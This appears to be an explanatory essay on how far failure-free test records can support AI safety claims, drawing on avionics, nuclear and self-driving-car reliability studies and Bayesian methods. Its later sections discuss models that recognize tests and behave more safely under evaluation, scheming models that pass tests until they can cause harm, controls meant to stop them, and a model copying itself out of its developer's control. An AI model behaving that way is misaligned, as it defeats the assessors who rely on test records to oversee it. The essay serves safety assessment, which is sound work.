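Suppose graders read n independent conversations and find no dangerous answer. If the chance of a dangerous answer is p, a clean record of that length has the probability (1 − p)^n. An assessor can rule out every value of p that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value she can't rule out is the 95% upper bound, which solves

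(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n. Statisticians round this to 3/n and call it the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

This is a Neyman-Pearson test with the burden of proof on the developer. The last row of the table uses a target for catastrophic failures of a single avionics function, cited in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013).

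| Claim | Limit | Failure-free record needed (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 1 in a million conversations | About 3 million conversations |
| Claim B | 1 in 10,000 per year | About 30,000 years |
| Aviation target | 1 in a billion hours | About 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years for one unit |

Testing Claim A directly is feasible because a popular model quickly accumulates 3 million conversations. Most of the work is in grading them. A person who spent two minutes on each would need 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years, so software would have to do most of the grading. If the graders catch only half of the dangerous answers, the test requires 6 million conversations.

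Claim B is impractical to test directly. Even if an assessor pooled data from 25 similar models, the models would need to run for about 1,200 years without a catastrophe.

As Kalra and Paddock explain in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, the 95% is the chance, before the test, that the method will produce a bound at or above the true rate. Once the data are in, the bound either is or isn't at or above that rate. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, is less careful and describes the 95% as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the property in question. An assessor with 3 million clean conversations can't conclude from them alone that her credence in Claim A should be 95%, because that credence also depends on her prior.

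A safe model can easily fail this test. A model that gives dangerous answers at half the permitted rate would get through 3 million conversations without one only 22% of the time, and a model at a tenth of the permitted rate would do so 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model needs a rate about 58 times lower than the limit. The developer could instead plan a longer test that allows some failures. Allowing one dangerous answer requires about 4.7 million conversations, and allowing two requires 6.3 million. But the developer has to choose the length beforehand, because extending the test after each failure gives the model extra chances to pass.

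### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could establish the reliability that aircraft software needs. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, ten times stricter than the hourly target in the table. A system that just met it would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so a single unit would run for about 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 units would need 114 years. One failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

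Testing would still take too long if testers repaired each fault as they found it and extrapolated from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But the remaining faults would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd. For the other five programs, the last repair would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

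Fault-tolerant designs seem more promising. Three teams write separate versions of the same program, and the computer follows the majority, so the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more coincide in a given run is about

3 × (10^−6)² = 3 × 10^−12.

At one run per second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is then about 1 in 100 million. Testers could check the one-in-a-million figure for each version and calculate the system's chance of failure from it.

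The calculation holds only if the versions fail independently. Otherwise, the hourly chance of failure could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100, because the versions might all fail on the same inputs. In the formula, the probability that two versions fail together is not multiplied by any other small probability. It must therefore be as low as the target for the whole system, and measuring it takes as long as testing the whole system.

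Butler and Finelli give an example of how a long test could mislead. Each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if the versions were independent, they would fail together only about once in several billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

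There is evidence that the independence assumption is wrong for ordinary software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Other researchers dispute the credibility of such experiments, but Butler and Finelli's argument doesn't depend on who is right. An experiment can detect joint failures only in fairly unreliable programs, where they are common enough to count, so it can't establish independence for software that almost never fails. A developer who uses one language model to check another has the same problem, and it is probably worse if both models learned from similar data.

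Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes about 16 months instead of a million years. They thought few safety-critical computers were like this, but many uses of language models are, because a developer can run thousands of conversations at once. This is part of why Claim A is testable.

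Aircraft software is far more reliable than testing alone can show. According to Bishop, people often put the practical limit of testing at a failure rate of about one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 hours. With 100 critical systems per aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, the higher of those rates would allow 500,000 fatal airliner accidents annually. The actual number was about 40 a year from all causes. The reasons for trusting the software before its first flight must therefore come from somewhere other than testing.

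Bishop suggests one possible source, which is that engineers can repair a fault across a whole fleet after its first failures. Suppose the software contains N dangerous faults, each failure leads to a successful repair with probability p_fix, and each failure causes an accident with probability p_acc. If the operator grounds the fleet during repairs, the expected number of accidents over its lifetime is at most

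N × p_acc / p_fix.

With one fault, a one in ten chance of a successful repair and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a failure causes an accident, the formula gives 0.01 expected accidents, whatever the failure rate. If each repair takes three months and the fleet keeps flying, the number rises only to 0.021. Over five years of sales, the average is close to one accident in a billion hours, compared with one in 10 million without repairs.

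The argument is attractive for AI because a developer can update every copy of a model at once. But it assumes that repairs don't introduce new faults and that the developer can estimate how many dangerous faults there are, which is hard for a model whose workings nobody fully understands. It also depends on most failures being harmless. If every failure were a catastrophe, the same formula would allow ten of them before a successful repair. Bishop acknowledges that early users may bear more of the risk and that regulators didn't accept such arguments.

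### A million copies

A developer might still hope to collect the hours in parallel. A million copies of a model, running day and night, would log 3 billion hours in about four months. No aircraft maker could do anything similar. If those hours were independent and failure-free, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in a billion hours.

Hours run by copies with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) can still count as separate trials if the copies receive unrelated inputs, because each hour is then a fresh sample of how that one model behaves. But a news event, a particular date or a change in a widely used website could reach many copies at once and make them fail together if they share a fault. Ladkin describes a program whose developers had deliberately tried to avoid any dependence on GPS and assured assessors that it had none. When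 the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Running a million copies for years within range of a good signal would not have revealed the dependence.

Suppose some condition arises once in ten years and makes every copy fail for an hour. Each copy's true failure rate is then about one in 88,000 hours, more than 10,000 times the aviation target. But the condition has a 97% chance of not arising in any given four months, in which case the developer will have logged 3 billion failure-free hours. The developer has only a third of a year of exposure to triggers that affect all copies at once, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about nine such events a year.

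Shared faults can also do more harm than separate ones, as the CrowdStrike update did. A million agents making the same mistake on the same day could cause a catastrophe even if one agent alone could not.

Running more copies also increases the expected number of accidents. At one failure in a billion hours, a single unit would almost never fail, but a million copies running continuously would fail about nine times a year. If society will tolerate a fixed number of accidents a year, a developer who doubles the number of copies must halve the permitted rate. The test then needs twice the exposure, so it takes as long as before. Claim B counts all copies of a model together, so they contribute one year of exposure per year however many there are.

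The rule of three also requires future use to resemble the record. Ladkin's example is software with a hidden maintenance mode. A customer's inputs may match the historical record except for one occasional combination that switches the mode on, and the software will then fail in a way that could not be foreseen from the record. With a language model, that combination could be a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past its safeguards. If somebody discovered one in the fifth month and posted it online, the record from the first four months would be poor evidence about how the model would behave in the sixth.

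By then the developer may have replaced the model. If a new version came out every two months, a million copies would run for only about 1.4 billion hours in total per version, which gives an upper bound of two failures per billion hours. To reduce that bound, the developer would have to pool data from several versions and argue that the latest is no worse than its predecessors.

Ladkin also asks that the software start each trial from a known state, so that earlier trials can't influence later ones. A chatbot that begins every conversation with the same weights and no memory of previous users meets this condition fairly well, but an agent that works for weeks and keeps notes does not. The agent's logs have the same weakness as those in a case Ladkin discusses. A client wants to use an operating system in a safety function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, more than three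 times what the rule requires for the client's target. But each run from start-up to shutdown is an enormous sequence of inputs that will probably never recur, so Ladkin sees no practical way to show that future runs will come from the same distribution.

Finally, someone has to notice every failure. If an agent plants a subtle back door in a company's code, the log will look clean until someone finds the back door. If people notice only one failure in 1,000, 3 billion apparently clean hours support a bound of one failure per million hours.

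### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A valve behaves the same way on a test bench as in a power station if the pressure and temperature are the same. A language model may behave differently in a test than in use, because the text of a test can reveal that it is a test. For example, the names may sound invented, or a supposed criminal may explain his plans too neatly. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize tests "evaluation awareness". If a model behaves more safely when it suspects a test, a failure-free record may overstate how safe it is in use.

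The effect on the bound is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model never gives a dangerous answer when it suspects a test. It suspects a share r of the test conversations and a share s of the real ones. After n clean test conversations, the upper bound on the rate in real use is about

3 × (1 − s) / ((1 − r) × n).

If r equals s, the model suspects it is being tested equally often in tests and in real use, and this is the ordinary rule of three. The statistics become misleading when the model suspects this more often in tests than in real use. The table assumes that the model never mistakes a real conversation for a test.

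| Share of tests the model suspects | Bound after 3 million clean tests | Clean tests needed for Claim A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 50% | 2 in a million | 6 million |
| 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 30 million |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 300 million |
| All | No bound | No number is enough |

The share that matters is how often the model suspects a test in conversations that could elicit a dangerous answer, and most conversations carry no such risk. Suppose the model suspects a test in 10% of test conversations overall but in 99% of those where a tester poses as an attacker. An assessor who used the average would add about a ninth to the number of tests. If only attackers can elicit dangerous answers, she needs 100 times the original number.

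She also can't easily measure r. She could count how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but it may recognize one without mentioning it. She could ask it to sort test transcripts from real ones, but a high score would show only that it can distinguish them when asked. During a task, it might not make that distinction, or might make it and behave no differently. Measuring evaluation awareness can therefore give her a reason to distrust a clean record, but not tell her how large a correction to make. For that, an assessor would have to compare how the model behaves in tests and in real use.

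The simplest remedy for Claim A is to grade a random sample of real conversations, since the claim is about those. A developer could start with a limited release to keep the danger small. Before release, it could give the new model prompts that real users had sent to the previous one. This works less well for agents, because someone has to simulate the websites, files and colleagues that the agent would encounter, and the agent may be able to tell from the simulation that it is being tested.

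### Self-driving cars

Fatal crashes are rare but countable, and self-driving cars are now approaching the mileage needed for the count to be informative. In 2013, human drivers in America had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. That distance is 3 divided by the death rate. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

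That was the most favourable case. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the cars' death rate to within 20%, if it was about the same as the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far, and there would be about 96 deaths. Google's cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles autonomously at the time, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't demonstrate safety by test-driving before they sold the cars to the public.

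Google's project became Waymo, which runs a taxi service without drivers. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But their figure requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just reach the 95% level. The national rate also includes motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

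Less severe crashes are easier to compare. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the human benchmark. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few crashes. For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction is 82%.

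The averages conceal some thin data. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for three areas, because it has had none there. The rule of three gives a more cautious reading of the same zeros, with rates per million miles:

| Area | Miles driven | Waymo's 95% upper bound | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
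| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The record is convincing in Los Angeles, only just convincing in Austin, and consistent with Waymo driving worse than humans in Atlanta. Some types of crash are still too rare to compare, even with all the cities combined. For example, Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

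Most of this evidence comes from Waymo itself, although other researchers can reproduce it from published data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the company's latest comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. It covers 56.7 million miles, eight times as many as the team's previous study, which was enough to divide the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

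The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has made its own comparison. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 68% lower than human drivers' over about 50 million miles, counting only crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. The institute could calculate rates only for Waymo, because companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and Waymo's competitors keep their mileage private. An outside assessor of Claim A would likewise be unable to calculate a rate if a developer published its dangerous answers but not the number of conversations.

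Even good records can mislead if the two sides count differently. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies with human ones. Among crashes above a severity threshold, 28% of the driverless ones injured somebody, against 66% of the human ones. But about half of the driverless cars were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Jang studied the outcomes of crashes rather than their frequency, so this doesn't overturn Waymo's results. Waymo also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82% as well.

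Waymo pools the crash records of all its software releases since it began driving without a human, because each release has too few miles on its own. The newest software accounts for a small part of the pooled record, so a new fault could have little effect on the total for some time. The company says it uses other evidence, set out in a safety case, to decide whether to release each version, and checks that process afterwards against the crash record.

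Kalra and Paddock were therefore right about testing before release. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and took about six years to approach 275 million miles. It collected nearly all its evidence while carrying passengers, which was tolerable because a crash usually harms only a few people and the service can continue. An assessor of Claim B can't wait for such a record, because the first failure would be the catastrophe the safety case was meant to prevent.

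## Adding prior knowledge to a record without failures

When a system has only a short record without failures, an assessor usually has other evidence about it. She may know how engineers built the system, what they verified and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with the record. The assessor first states her prior, which is her credences in the hypotheses before the test. She then multiplies the prior odds between any two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio of the test evidence.

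Suppose she considers only two rates for Claim A, 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, and graders find one dangerous answer in 100,000 conversations. That result is about four times as probable at the higher rate. If she started with even odds, her credence in the lower rate falls from 50% to about 20%. If she started at 90%, it falls to 69%, and she still thinks the developer is probably right. She hasn't used a cut-off in either case, so the method seems not to need a linking rule.

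### Whether anyone can test a credence

De Finetti would have denied that there was an unknown rate to discover. In his view, a credence is not a claim about the world, so no event can show it to be false. Credences can still be incoherent, which means that someone could trade bets with the person who holds them so that she loses money whatever happens. RobotCorp's budget, read as a set of credences, assigns 1 in 40,000 to harm from mistakes and the same to harm from scheming. No harm falls on both branches, so the credence in harm from either must be 1 in 20,000. If an assessor put it at 1 in 10,000, a bookmaker could sell her a bet on either harm at that price, buy the two separate bets from her for half as much, and keep the difference.

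People can also score credences once the outcome is known. De Finetti favoured a penalty equal to the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one forecaster gives Claim B's catastrophe a probability of 1 in 10,000 and another gives it 1 in 100. In a quiet year, the second forecaster's penalty is larger by 0.0001. If the catastrophe happens, the first forecaster's penalty is larger by about 0.02, which would take 197 quiet years to offset. Under the likelihood ratio, the figure was 463 years for the same two forecasts, so the choice of scoring rule is partly a convention too.

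On this view, testing a safety case means checking that its probabilities are consistent with one another, working out how new results should change them, and scoring the people who supplied them. These tests leave out much of what a regulator wants. A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe during the year at one in a billion and a critic who puts it at one in two can both be coherent, and scoring could separate them only after the year was over.

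De Finetti also proved that an assessor can use the mathematics of unknown rates without believing in chances. If she thinks that the order of good and bad answers in an indefinitely long series carries no information, her credences must match those of someone who believes in a fixed but unknown rate and has a prior over it. She must judge for herself whether the order matters. For example, it would matter if someone had posted a jailbreak partway through the series.

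The philosopher David Lewis accepted both chances and credences, and in 1980 he named a rule connecting them the "Principal Principle". Roughly, someone who knows that the chance of an event is 1 in 10,000, and has no inside information about the outcome, should have a credence of 1 in 10,000 that it will happen. The probability calculus doesn't require this. A person who was certain that a coin was fair and 90% sure that it would land heads would be unreasonable but coherent.

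The Principal Principle partly serves as a linking rule, because an assessor can use it to work out how strongly to expect a given record if a given rate is true. She needs those expectations to calculate a likelihood ratio, which measures, for example, how far one dangerous answer favours a rate of 1 in 100,000 over a rate of 1 in a million. The principle doesn't determine which rates to compare, how much to believe each one beforehand, or when to give up a claim. A Bayesian regulator still has to choose a prior and a minimum credence for approving a model, and both choices are as much a matter of convention as a 5% cut-off.

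### Starting from near-ignorance

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a clean record is worth to someone who knows almost nothing else. Suppose a program has run for a time t0 without failing, and failures arrive at random at an unknown constant rate. The observer starts with a flat prior, which gives equal weight to equal ranges of the rate. After the clean run, high rates have become much less credible than low ones. Averaging over all of them gives the chance of surviving for a further time t:

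t0 / (t0 + t).

The chance of going without failure for another period as long as the record is therefore only 50%. For a 90% chance, the period can be only a ninth as long as the record. A 50% chance of a billion hours without failure requires a billion such hours already on record.

A flat prior also gives the rule of three a Bayesian meaning. An assessor who started with a flat prior and then saw 3 million conversations without a failure would have 95% credence that the failure rate is below one in a million. Anyone who reads the rule's 95% as a credence is tacitly assuming a similar prior.

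Littlewood and Strigini admitted that their prior was unrealistic. It makes a rate between one and two failures an hour just as likely as a rate between zero and one, which few engineers would accept for a finished product. The prior is also flat only over the failure rate. An observer who instead spread her credence evenly over the average time between failures would get a different answer, and her ignorance gives her no reason to choose one scale over the other. Another common prior for representing ignorance gives no usable prediction when there have been no failures.

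They then tried stronger priors. In one example, an observer wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A clean test brings her to even odds only if she began with a 46% credence that the program would last that long, so the test adds just four percentage points. Anyone who is confident after a short test that a system is extremely reliable must have been nearly as confident before it.

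A good development process could be one source of such confidence, but a few successes don't justify much. If a company's method has produced n safe systems in n attempts, an observer who knew nothing about the method beforehand has a credence of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next system will be safe. After ten successes, that still leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure. The formula also assumes the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs.

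Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their main conclusion but changed the emphasis. They would now say much more about confidence in a claim, as distinct from the rate claimed. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the number of trials mattered less, and it mattered more whether the simulator and the method of checking results could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone could show, although other writers often attributed to them a limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

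Littlewood and Strigini added that good engineering practice, such as finding and removing bugs, may give an assessor reason to think that a program has no faults at all, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is below any particular figure if faults remain. They complained that nobody was collecting the data that would help, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

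### The least favourable prior

A full prior assigns a credence to every possible range of failure rates, but experts struggle to state even one or two of these credences. Statisticians usually supply the rest by choosing a convenient curve. The shape of the curve hardly matters when there are plenty of data, but it can determine the answer when there are no failures, even if nobody has a reason to believe in that shape.

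*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) proposed an alternative that later work calls conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the part of a prior that she can defend. Infinitely many complete priors fit that part, and the method finds the one that, once updated on the evidence, gives the safety claim the least support.

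Part of the motivation came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Experts could not agree that the software in its main protection system would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor needed it to act. The reviewers went back to the safety case for the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup. At one stage people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident in 1 in 10,000, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as true. Bishop and colleagues asked when that would be justified. Before any testing, it requires 99.91% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 figure, because in the worst case, if the expert is wrong, the system fails on every demand.

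Testing quickly rules out the worst of those possibilities. An expert who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands must at first allow for about a 1 in 95 chance of failure. After 50 demands without a failure, she need only allow for a chance of about 1 in 1,750.

For Claim A, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million, ten times better than the limit. She says nothing about the other 10%. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10 million, the rate in that range most likely to spoil a clean record. It puts the 10% just above 1 in a million, where the model breaks the limit but is as likely as possible to look safe. After n million clean conversations, her confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million is

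0.9 × e^(−0.1n) / (0.9 × e^(−0.1n) + 0.1 × e^(−n)).

This gives 95.7% after a million conversations and 99.3% after three million. The table shows how much depends on where she starts.

| Prior confidence | After 1 million clean | After 3 million clean | Clean conversations for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in 1 in 10 million | 21% | 62% | 5.7 million |
| 50% in 1 in 10 million | 71% | 94% | 3.3 million |
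| 90% in 1 in 10 million | 95.7% | 99.3% | 0.8 million |
| 90% in 1 in a million | 90% | 90% | No number is enough |

In the last row, the assessor is 90% confident that the model meets the limit but has no more specific belief about its rate. The least favourable prior then puts 90% of her credence exactly at 1 in a million and 10% just above it. The clean record is almost equally likely under either rate, so the likelihood ratio is essentially 1 and her confidence stays at 90%. The test raises her confidence only if she has some reason to think the model is well inside the limit.

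She also can't end up with a better figure than the one she started from. However long the record, the method can't support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 20 million, because her prior allows a rate of exactly 1 in 10 million. Bishop and colleagues show that this changes if she assigns some probability to the system having no faults. Doing so may be reasonable for a simple shutdown device, but it is hard to justify for a language model.

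The method adds very little support to Claim B. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is at most 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit. One year without a catastrophe raises her confidence that the limit is met from 90% to 90.0008%.

### Cars, deaths and new versions

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. In its example, an assessor wants 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers did in 2013. By the rule of three, this takes 275 million miles without a death. She needs only 69 million if she is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, but 476 million if she is only 10% confident of that. A conservative assessor with a weak prior therefore needs more miles than the ordinary test requires.

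Deaths make the method much stricter. After one death, the assessor with the strong prior needs 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of about four deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion with a flat prior. In an example with 43 deaths and a limit slightly below the human rate, she needs 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion. After a death, the least favourable prior changes to one in which the car, if safe at all, is almost perfectly safe, which makes the death very surprising.

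The result then depends heavily on how safe the assessor thinks a system could be. Suppose that the assessor in Claim A has 90% confidence in 1 in 10 million, and that graders find one dangerous answer in 3 million conversations. If she assumes that no model could do better than one in a billion, her confidence in Claim A's limit falls to 15%, and she needs 7.7 million conversations in total to reach 95%. If she assumes that the best possible rate is one in a trillion, her confidence falls to about 0.02%, and she needs 14.6 million. If she allows a rate of zero, one failure permanently reduces her confidence to zero. A conventional test that allows for one failure needs 4.7 million conversations and makes no assumption about the best possible rate. Since nobody can measure that rate, the conservative method seems hard to use after a failure, at least for systems as new as these.

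Zhao and colleagues also considered updates to the car. If the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse, the old miles count in full. If she is 99% sure, the new version must drive about 19 million miles of its own. If she is 80% sure, it must drive about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch. The new version can need more miles because the strong prior applied only to the old one, and she believes only that the new one is probably no worse. AI developers would face this problem constantly because they replace their models every few months.

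### When the trials may not be independent

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) showed that a clean record can weaken a safety case, unlike in the examples so far, if the assessor doubts that test results are independent. They described each system by two unknown numbers, the overall failure rate and the chance that a failure is followed by another. If that chance is higher than the overall failure rate, failures come in clusters, and so do successes.

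In the first example, the assessor is 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. She also gives some credence to clustering. Her confidence rises at first as clean trials accumulate, then falls. Even a system that meets the stricter figure should fail eventually, so as the clean run grows improbably long, it becomes more plausible that something about the tests keeps producing successes whether or not the system is reliable. The test cases might all be easy, or the checker might be missing failures.

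The decline doesn't happen if the system may have no faults, because a faultless system explains an endless clean run equally well. But the assessor's confidence still levels off, because faultlessness and clustering predict the same record. If she starts with 70% confidence that there are no faults and 10% that results cluster, her confidence approaches 87.5%. To reach 95%, she would have to start with less than about 4% confidence in clustering.

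In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, a few scattered failures give the assessor more confidence than no failures would, because they show that the tests can produce failures. The same reasoning applies to a model that recognizes tests. If graders have read 50 million test conversations without finding any dangerous answers, an assessor may reasonably question the graders or the prompts.

### Deploying in stages

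An operator can begin with a small deployment and expand it as the clean record grows, which engineers call confidence bootstrapping. Bishop and two co-authors consider this inevitable, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), because safety claims made before deployment have an appreciable chance of being wrong. Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the method of Bishop and co-authors, which uses conservative Bayesian inference to predict safe operation over a limited future period. The prediction improves as experience accumulates.

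A simple example shows how prior knowledge can help. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a model is too safe to cause any incident during the whole rollout, and has no view about the remaining 10%. Before the first stage, she can guarantee only a 90% chance of completing it without an incident. After one clean stage, the chance that another of the same length will be clean is at least 97.4%, however the remaining 10% is distributed, compared with 50% under the flat prior. Even if the next stage is nine times as long, the chance is still at least 92.9%.

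The first stage is the riskiest per unit of exposure, so the operator wants to limit the harm that could occur during it. This is easy with cars, because ten cars can do less damage than 10,000. It is harder with a model that could copy itself out of the company's control, because a single copy might be enough to cause the harm. An operator may also reach full deployment before encountering any of the rare conditions that make every copy fail together.

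### What the log leaves out

Like the prior, a log that records failures but not their type can make a careful calculation too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad examined such logs in the same August 2026 paper. Their example is a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous one. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real fleet.

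Knowing the type of a failure makes no difference until one occurs. After one failure, an assessor who doesn't know its type can regain 95% confidence with a finite number of further successes, but one who knows the type and has set a lower limit only on the total failure rate can never regain it. Suppose the failure was a false alarm. Her prior allows for the possibility that a good monitor never raises false alarms and makes only the other kind of mistake, in which case the false alarm proves that this monitor isn't good.

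If she can justify a small minimum rate for each type, recovery becomes possible but slow. In one example, after about 900 billion successes and one failure, she needs roughly 10 trillion more successes, about a thousand times as many as the assessor with the vaguer log. The vaguer log therefore makes the monitor look better, even though both assessors used a worst-case method, because the method guarantees caution only relative to the evidence it is given. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the result for every combination of failure types that fits the log and reporting the lowest.

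AI developers have monitors of this kind. A filter on dangerous answers can err by blocking a harmless question or by letting a harmful one through, and a log entry of "one filter error" could mean either. Claim A concerns only the second kind of error, so an assessor should insist that the developer record which kind occurred.

### Where a prior for AI could come from

All these calculations start from a figure such as 90%, which somebody has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest finding out what fraction of earlier systems verified in the same way were really free of dangerous faults. For self-driving cars, an assessor might rely on a simple safety monitor that can stop the vehicle, because engineers can verify it by ordinary methods even if they can't verify the driving software. Salako and Muhammad also suggest using evidence from independent tests, the rigour of the development process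 and structured interviews with experts, which American nuclear regulators have used when data were scarce. They accept that such evidence may not lead to a single correct figure, and advise repeating the calculation with other defensible values.

Much of this is unavailable for a frontier model. Engineers can verify a permission system around the model, but not the model itself. Few past models are comparable, and each new one differs from them in the abilities that make it worrying. An assessor who knew only that a developer had released six models without a catastrophe would use the formula for successful methods to calculate a 1 in 8 chance that the seventh would cause one. Hardly anyone believes that figure, so people must be drawing on other knowledge, which a safety case should make explicit.

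Scheming makes the difficulty worse. Before seeing any test results, some AI safety researchers consider it fairly likely that a model more capable than the best human experts would scheme. They expect much of that doubt to remain after testing, because a scheming model has a reason to behave well whenever it might be under test. Estimates of the probability of scheming would therefore depend heavily on the prior. These researchers conclude that if such a model arrives within a few years, its developer probably won't be able to make a high-assurance safety case, one that puts the risk at a small fraction of 1%.

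Assessors who start with different credences can still disagree after seeing strong evidence. Suppose two assessors begin with credences of 5% and 50% that a model schemes, and then see evidence that is ten times more probable if it doesn't. Their credences fall to about 0.5% and 9%. To get down to 0.1%, the first would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 53, and the second about 1,000. Good behaviour in tests may provide much weaker evidence. If a scheming model would pass a test nine times in ten and one that doesn't scheme would always pass, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Repeating the test adds little if the model recognizes it each time.

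Conservative Bayesian inference can't fix the calculation. If an assessor is 90% confident that the model isn't scheming, the method assigns the other 10% to the least favourable case, a schemer that behaves perfectly until it has an opportunity to do serious harm. That schemer produces the same clean record as an honest model, so her confidence stays at 90%, as it did when her prior concerned only the target.

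Defenders of safety cases can reply that the developer only needs a low probability of catastrophe, and controls may stop a scheming model from causing one. To get that probability down to 0.1%, the assessor left with a 0.5% probability of scheming needs controls that fail against a schemer at most about one time in five, while the assessor left at 9% needs them to fail at most about one time in 90. A developer can gather evidence about the failure rate by having people or other models play the schemer and try to defeat the controls. The pessimists take this reply seriously, but doubt that controls can reduce the risk even tenfold when the model outperforms human experts, especially if the developer is in a hurry.

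A different reply is that better evidence could overwhelm the prior. If researchers could read a model's aims from its internal workings, a schemer might be unable to fake the result, and the likelihood ratio could be far above ten. But researchers would have to measure how often the technique detects real schemers. They can test it on models deliberately trained to scheme, though these may be easier to catch than models that developed scheming on their own.

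A safety case that leaves out the prior still depends on one. A developer who calls a model safe because it passed its tests has assumed that scheming was unlikely to begin with. The pessimists' figures are open to the same challenge, since nobody has a record of comparable models from which to derive 50% either. An assessor therefore has reason to ask for the prior and to repeat the calculation with the one held by the developer's best-informed critics. If the risk is below the limit only with a prior of 5%, the developer has to defend that 5% with something other than more clean tests of the same kind.

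## Estimating rare failures from common ones

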